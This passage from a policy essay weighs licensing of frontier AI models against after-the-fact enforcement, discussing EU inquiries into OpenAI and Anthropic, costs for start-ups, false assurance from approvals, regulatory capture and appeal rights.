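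On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Almost seven months after the RubyGems incident, the Commission had not opened a formal case, although for nearly three of those months it did not yet have the power to enforce these rules.

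Its powers would only partly fit such a case. An order to withdraw a model from the market achieves little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer had solved the safety problem. Such a restriction would be closer to a condition on testing than to a release licence.

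### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing worry that it would entrench the companies that already lead the field. Suppose an application costs €5 million in tests, lawyers and fees. That is 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €20 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up with €20 million. Established companies would also have more experience of what the regulator wants, and might have helped to write its standards.

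Requiring licences only for the most capable models would partly address the burden on small companies. €5 million would add little to the cost of training such a model, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model would not have to apply. The regulator could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. Self-assessment has fixed costs too, since a small company may need the same lawyer and impact assessment as a large one.

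These measures would not remove the problem. If someone found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model, the application would be expensive mainly for newcomers. University laboratories and developers who give their models away might have no revenue to pay for it. Delay would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten. A legislature would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth some loss of competition, which depends on how dangerous the models are.

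### Would approval give false assurance?

A licence could make people less careful. A hospital might stop doing its own tests on an approved model, or investors might assume that the government had ruled out a disaster. Officials who had approved a model might also be slow to admit a mistake. The danger is greatest if the tests are weak, because the public sees the approval but not the uncertainty behind it.

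But companies can give false assurance without a licence. OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did not do so for its latest releases and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, people who relied on the commitment had less protection than they thought. No official had to confirm that the assessments existed before the models came out, whereas a licensing body could at least have refused an incomplete application.

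A well-designed licence could also make people less likely to overestimate what it covers. The regulator could publish what it had and had not tested, and make the approval expire after a year. The law could keep the developer liable for harm even if the developer had met every condition of the licence. That would give the developer a reason to act on a danger the regulator had missed, at least to the extent that it could pay for the resulting harm.

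### Would the regulator serve the industry?

Frontier AI seems unusually exposed to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. The regulator would deal with the same few companies all year, depend on them for information and hire from the same small group of experts as they do. A licence would also be worth a lot of money, so the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for easy conditions, or for conditions their rivals could not meet.

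After-the-fact enforcement does not avoid this risk. Zhou describes how Meta changed its terms of service shortly before the GDPR took effect so it could claim a contract with its users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. Ireland's authority was inclined to accept the argument. Other European authorities objected, the EDPB overruled Ireland, and Meta received fines totalling €390 million. Ireland's first position may have been an honest reading of the law rather than a sign of capture, but either way the one-stop shop let other regulators correct it.

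A licensing system could copy that safeguard by letting an independent panel see the evidence before a decision, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and allowing outsiders to appeal approvals and companies to appeal refusals. Such rights would slow approvals, and a company could use them to delay a competitor.

They would also be less useful against a government that wanted to punish a company, because a refusal takes effect at once and an appeal may take years. Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department within three weeks, before any court had ruled on the letter. A licensing law would need a fast appeal and a judge who could restore access while the appeal was pending. Otherwise, a company could win its case long after its customers had left.
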